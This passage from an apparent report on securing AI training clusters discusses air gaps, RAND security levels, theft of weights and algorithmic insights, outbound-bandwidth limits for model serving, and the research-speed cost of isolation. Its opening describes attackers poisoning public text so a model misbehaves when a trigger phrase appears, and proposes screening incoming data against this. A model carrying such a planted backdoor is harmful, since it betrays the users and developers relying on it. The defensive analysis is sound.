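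Most of this material moves into the isolated cluster, which is the easier direction at the laboratories. An AI company has more reason than the laboratories to worry about incoming files, because its model learns from them. An attacker could publish text that trains the model to misbehave when a certain phrase later appears in its input. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want all outside data held in a physically separate area while software screens it, and they want people to examine at least a sample of what the software flags.

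If the training data contains 15 trillion tokens and the software flags one in 10,000, one person would need about 40 years of full-time work to read the flagged text, so sampling is the only practical choice. According to the draft standard, even the best detection isn't good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

### When the code is the secret

The laboratories could run Ares and MARBL in the open because much of what they must protect is in the inputs and results. An AI company is in nearly the opposite position. Much of its training data comes from the public web, and it sells the model's answers to anyone who pays. Its secrets include the training code, the recipe for mixing the data, and what its researchers have learned from small experiments.

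*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), calls these secrets "algorithmic insights". It cites research showing that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole a year's worth of methods could match the company's progress with roughly a third of the computing. Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief one model, stolen methods can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has enough chips, data and engineers to use them.

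Methods are also much smaller than weights. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, compares stealing one kilobyte of important secrets with stealing two terabytes of weights. He calls the difference about a millionfold, but his figures give two billionfold. The one-megabit-per-second limit that would delay the weights for months would delay the kilobyte by eight thousandths of a second. A spy may not even need a network. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the one behind the transformer, the design used in most language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

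An air gap around the largest cluster therefore does little to protect methods that researchers develop elsewhere. Moving all that research behind the air gap would help, but methods also exist in documents, conversations and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the complete isolation of insights "extremely difficult, possibly even infeasible".

A company can still use an open cluster if it protects its weights and its methods to different standards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. Such a company accepts that a capable state might learn how it trains models, but tries to stop that state from taking the models. That risk is easier to accept for a method that rivals will discover within weeks than for one that could give the company a lead for years. The company could also limit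 the open cluster to published methods and code from an earlier generation, which would be enough for most work with vendors.

### A restricted cluster in between

Livermore faced a milder version of this problem and moved its more sensitive unclassified work to the Restricted Zone. An AI company could likewise move its current training code and small experiments to a restricted cluster that only its own staff could log in to. Staff could still download software and look things up online through a gateway that the company monitors. Vendors and outside researchers would use the open cluster.

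RAND's level 3 measures for protecting methods would suit such a cluster. They include a ban on personal devices and removable drives, software that monitors for data leaving the cluster, and a separate environment for copying in other people's code. But level 3 isn't meant to stop leading state hackers. Level 4 adds air gaps for production networks that handle the methods and forbids AI coding assistants that run on outside computers. A restricted cluster with an internet connection can't meet level 4.

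The SL5 draft puts the middle tier behind the air gap. Researchers and AI models can try out code in the wider isolated network, outside the weight enclaves, before anyone has fully reviewed it. This protects methods better than an internet-connected cluster, but programmers lose online tools and quick help from vendors. A company could reasonably begin with a connected middle tier designed so that staff can disconnect it later.

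An AI company's restricted cluster should have its own storage, unlike the Restricted Zone at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Livermore gave that zone and the Collaboration Zone separate home directories but let them share their largest file systems. An intruder who took control of the shared storage might be able to reach both zones. The company should keep even the weights of its small test models on the restricted cluster's storage. These models cost little to train, but their weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

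### What small runs can predict

A cluster a tenth the size of the isolated one can do a tenth as much arithmetic in the same time. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. If a company shrinks the model and its training data by the same factor, the small cluster can train a model about a third the size of the full one on about a third as much data.

Such a run can predict a good deal about the full one. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tested a simple formula at Apple:

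−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of test questions the model answers correctly, adjusted for lucky guesses, and C is the amount of computing used in training. Researchers estimate the constants A and α from smaller runs, separately for each test. For example, if a model scores 60% and α is 0.3, ten times the computing would halve the left side of the formula, raising the score to about 77%.

The Apple team estimated the constants from its smaller runs, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing. Across 12 tests, the predictions were off by two percentage points on average and by 5.6 points at worst, on school mathematics problems. A tenth-size cluster would need to predict across a slightly larger gap in computing. Krajewski and colleagues also note that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's overall results on a coding test from models trained with a thousandth of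 the computing, though some individual problems didn't follow the overall trend.

These predictions depend on careful experiments. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 4 million to 268 million parameters and found that the smallest are very sensitive to *hyperparameters*, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as how much to adjust the weights at each step. With only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, the results showed no reliable trend from one size to the next. The trend was clear with 64 combinations and accurate with 256.

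Larger models were less sensitive to the choice of settings. The share of random settings that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. A company should therefore use much of its small cluster for hundreds of short runs and save its largest jobs for checking the trend. The smallest models in the study trained in under an hour on one GPU.

Small runs are better for comparing designs than for forecasting exact results. Lourie and colleagues used them to study where a model should rescale the numbers passing through it, a question that had taken the field years to settle. They found that rescaling before each main step works better as models grow. A comparison at one size might not have shown this. They also warn that small errors add up when researchers extend a trend to much larger models.

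The next difficulty is connecting a model's *loss*, its average error in predicting text, with what it can do. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that a single curve linked loss to test scores across every training method and model size it compared. Lourie and colleagues rely on a similar relationship, but only when the training data stays the same. They expect research on data to need other techniques, so a small cluster may be less useful for choosing a data recipe than for choosing a design.

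Further training after the main run also makes the predictions less reliable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that this training can change a model's scores substantially without any more computing in the main run, and that models trained with similar amounts of computing vary widely. The Apple results cover only the main run.

An open cluster a tenth the size of the isolated one may also be too small for AI development. El Capitan can be ten times the size of Tuolumne because most of the weapons work happens on the classified side. In AI, Lourie and colleagues report that experiments, rather than the final training run, account for most of the cost of developing a model. If a company spent 60% of its computing on experiments and ran them all on the open side, its development clusters would have to be larger than the isolated one.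 The company could instead run many of the experiments on the isolated cluster, but they would be slower to set up and would take computing time from the main runs.

### Failures that need the full run

In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. With a tenth as many GPUs and the same failure rate per GPU, there would be one about every 31 hours.

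The difference affects how often a run should save a checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints, each failure would waste half an hour of work on average. That is under 2% of the small cluster's time but about 16% of the full cluster's, not counting restart time. In 2003, Tomkins and Camp treated the average time between interruptions on Red Storm as more important than the share of time a machine was available. A machine that fails often but restarts quickly can be available nearly all day and still never finish a long calculation.

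Training can also run into problems that appear only at full scale. When Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, its loss suddenly jumped on about 20 occasions. Google reported in 2022 that this had not happened with the two smaller versions, the larger of which had 62 billion parameters and used roughly a ninth as much computing. A trial on a cluster a tenth the size could therefore have given no warning of the problem.

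Google's engineers dealt with the jumps by going back to an earlier checkpoint and skipping some of the data. The same data caused no trouble at a different point in training, so the fault depended on the state of the weights as well as the data. Testing the whole cluster in the open with a disposable model would probably expose the hardware failures but might miss this kind of fault, so the company needs people with access to the isolated cluster who can diagnose it.

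Those people can't easily send the evidence to anyone else. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that a checkpoint, which is used to recover a long run, is also a portable copy of the model. Checkpoints are therefore the files the company most wants to keep inside, even though they are the most useful ones for investigating a failure.

### Getting a model to its users

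A weapons laboratory can leave its simulation results on the classified network because the people who need them have accounts there, but an AI company that sells access to its models has to connect those models to customers.

The company could copy the finished weights to a separate serving system and keep the training cluster isolated, along with its unreleased models and checkpoints. The transfer is risky because nobody can read through a file of two trillion bytes to make sure it contains only the intended model. Livermore's reviewers have to reject binary files for that reason. Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to approve sensitive operations on weights, including at least one with the highest level of vetting. That makes it harder for one dishonest employee to send out the wrong file, but the copied weights are still only as safe as the serving system.

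RAND's design for a highly secure serving centre would protect them better. It divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses one-way links to control what passes between them. Engineers would prove mathematically that critical components behave as intended. RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Their fixed software would be hard to work with for a company that updates its product every few weeks.

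If the weights stay inside the training cluster, requests have to come in and answers have to go out. The SL5 draft allows this for the company's own staff. Its limit on outbound data protects a model used by a few hundred researchers well, but would give almost no protection to a mass-market product, because the answers add up to a much larger volume. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, one megabit per second is enough for about 600 people at once. A million people would need 1.6 gigabits per second, and a two-terabyte model could leave through a connection of that size in under three hours.

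The draft suggests ways to reduce the outbound data, such as sending only the model's final answer without its written reasoning. If that shortened the output by nine-tenths, the same connection could serve ten times as many people, which is still far too few for a popular chatbot.

Some companies may prefer *confidential computing*, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the system. A white paper by Anthropic and Irregular applies this to serving AI models, where it can protect users' conversations, the weights or both. Irregular says that RAND strongly recommends the technology for models at levels 4 and 5 where it is available. But Thiergart and colleagues found gaps in current products. Memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and manufacturers' security claims don't cover physical attacks.

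None of these arrangements stops a customer from using a model's answers to train a similar one, a technique called distillation. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage says this is hard to prevent without making the product less useful. The company could also use distillation itself, keeping its best model inside, training a smaller one on that model's answers, and giving customers only the smaller one. Theft of the product would then do less damage, but the company would earn less from its best model unless it could use that model itself, for example to do research.

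### The cost in research speed

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* gives the clearest account of how security specialists see the trade-off. The experts generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong protection would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether it was worth it. Only one of the 20 participants was there as an expert in AI research, so the exercise is better evidence about attacks than about how much protection would slow researchers down.

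The highest level described by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues includes travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and possibly living quarters on site. Nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which would be a particular problem in AI research, where people often combine ideas from several areas. Brundage, who used to work on policy research at OpenAI, similarly objects that if information were divided up, fewer people would see each research problem and progress might slow.

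*Lock Down the Labs*, in *Situational Awareness*, takes the opposite view, that a research lead is worth nothing if China can steal the weights or the key methods. This is too strong, because a thief would still need computing power and skilled people, and the methods soon go out of date. But a company might reasonably accept slower progress if it expected a rival to copy most of its discoveries.

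Estimates of the delay are scarce. Dean forecast that raising the protection of weights from level 3 to level 5 would take about 12 months, even as a top-priority government effort, and that protecting methods would take longer. His forecast was part of a scenario about AI development up to 2027 and drew partly on anonymous polls of security professionals. It covers the time needed to put the protection in place, not the continuing loss of speed afterwards.

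The rate of progress that RAND cites gives a rough idea of that continuing loss. At that rate, better methods halve the computing needed for the same result every eight months. If isolation made research 20% slower, each halving would take ten months. After two years, the company's methods would be about five times as efficient as at the start, instead of eight times, and it would need about 1.5 times as much computing to keep up with a company that had not slowed down. The 20% is an assumption, and the gap would be smaller if the company could also learn from published research.

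An open development cluster can reduce the time programmers spend waiting to move code onto an isolated one. Suppose a programmer tries ten versions of a change in a day, and each takes 15 minutes to cross a one-way link like Livermore's. She would wait two and a half hours for the transfers, plus the time staff need to test and sign each version. If she could try the first nine on the development cluster, she would wait for only one transfer. This would save the most time on kernels and ordinary software faults, and the least on problems that appear only with the full model.

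Automation may eventually make isolation less of a burden. Thiergart and colleagues expect AI models on the isolated cluster to write and run many of the experiments there, without having to send each version across the gap. Dean expected automation to let a leading company cut the number of employees with access to its latest methods from about 2,000 to 200, and then to 100. He still thought a determined state would probably have at least one spy among the 200.
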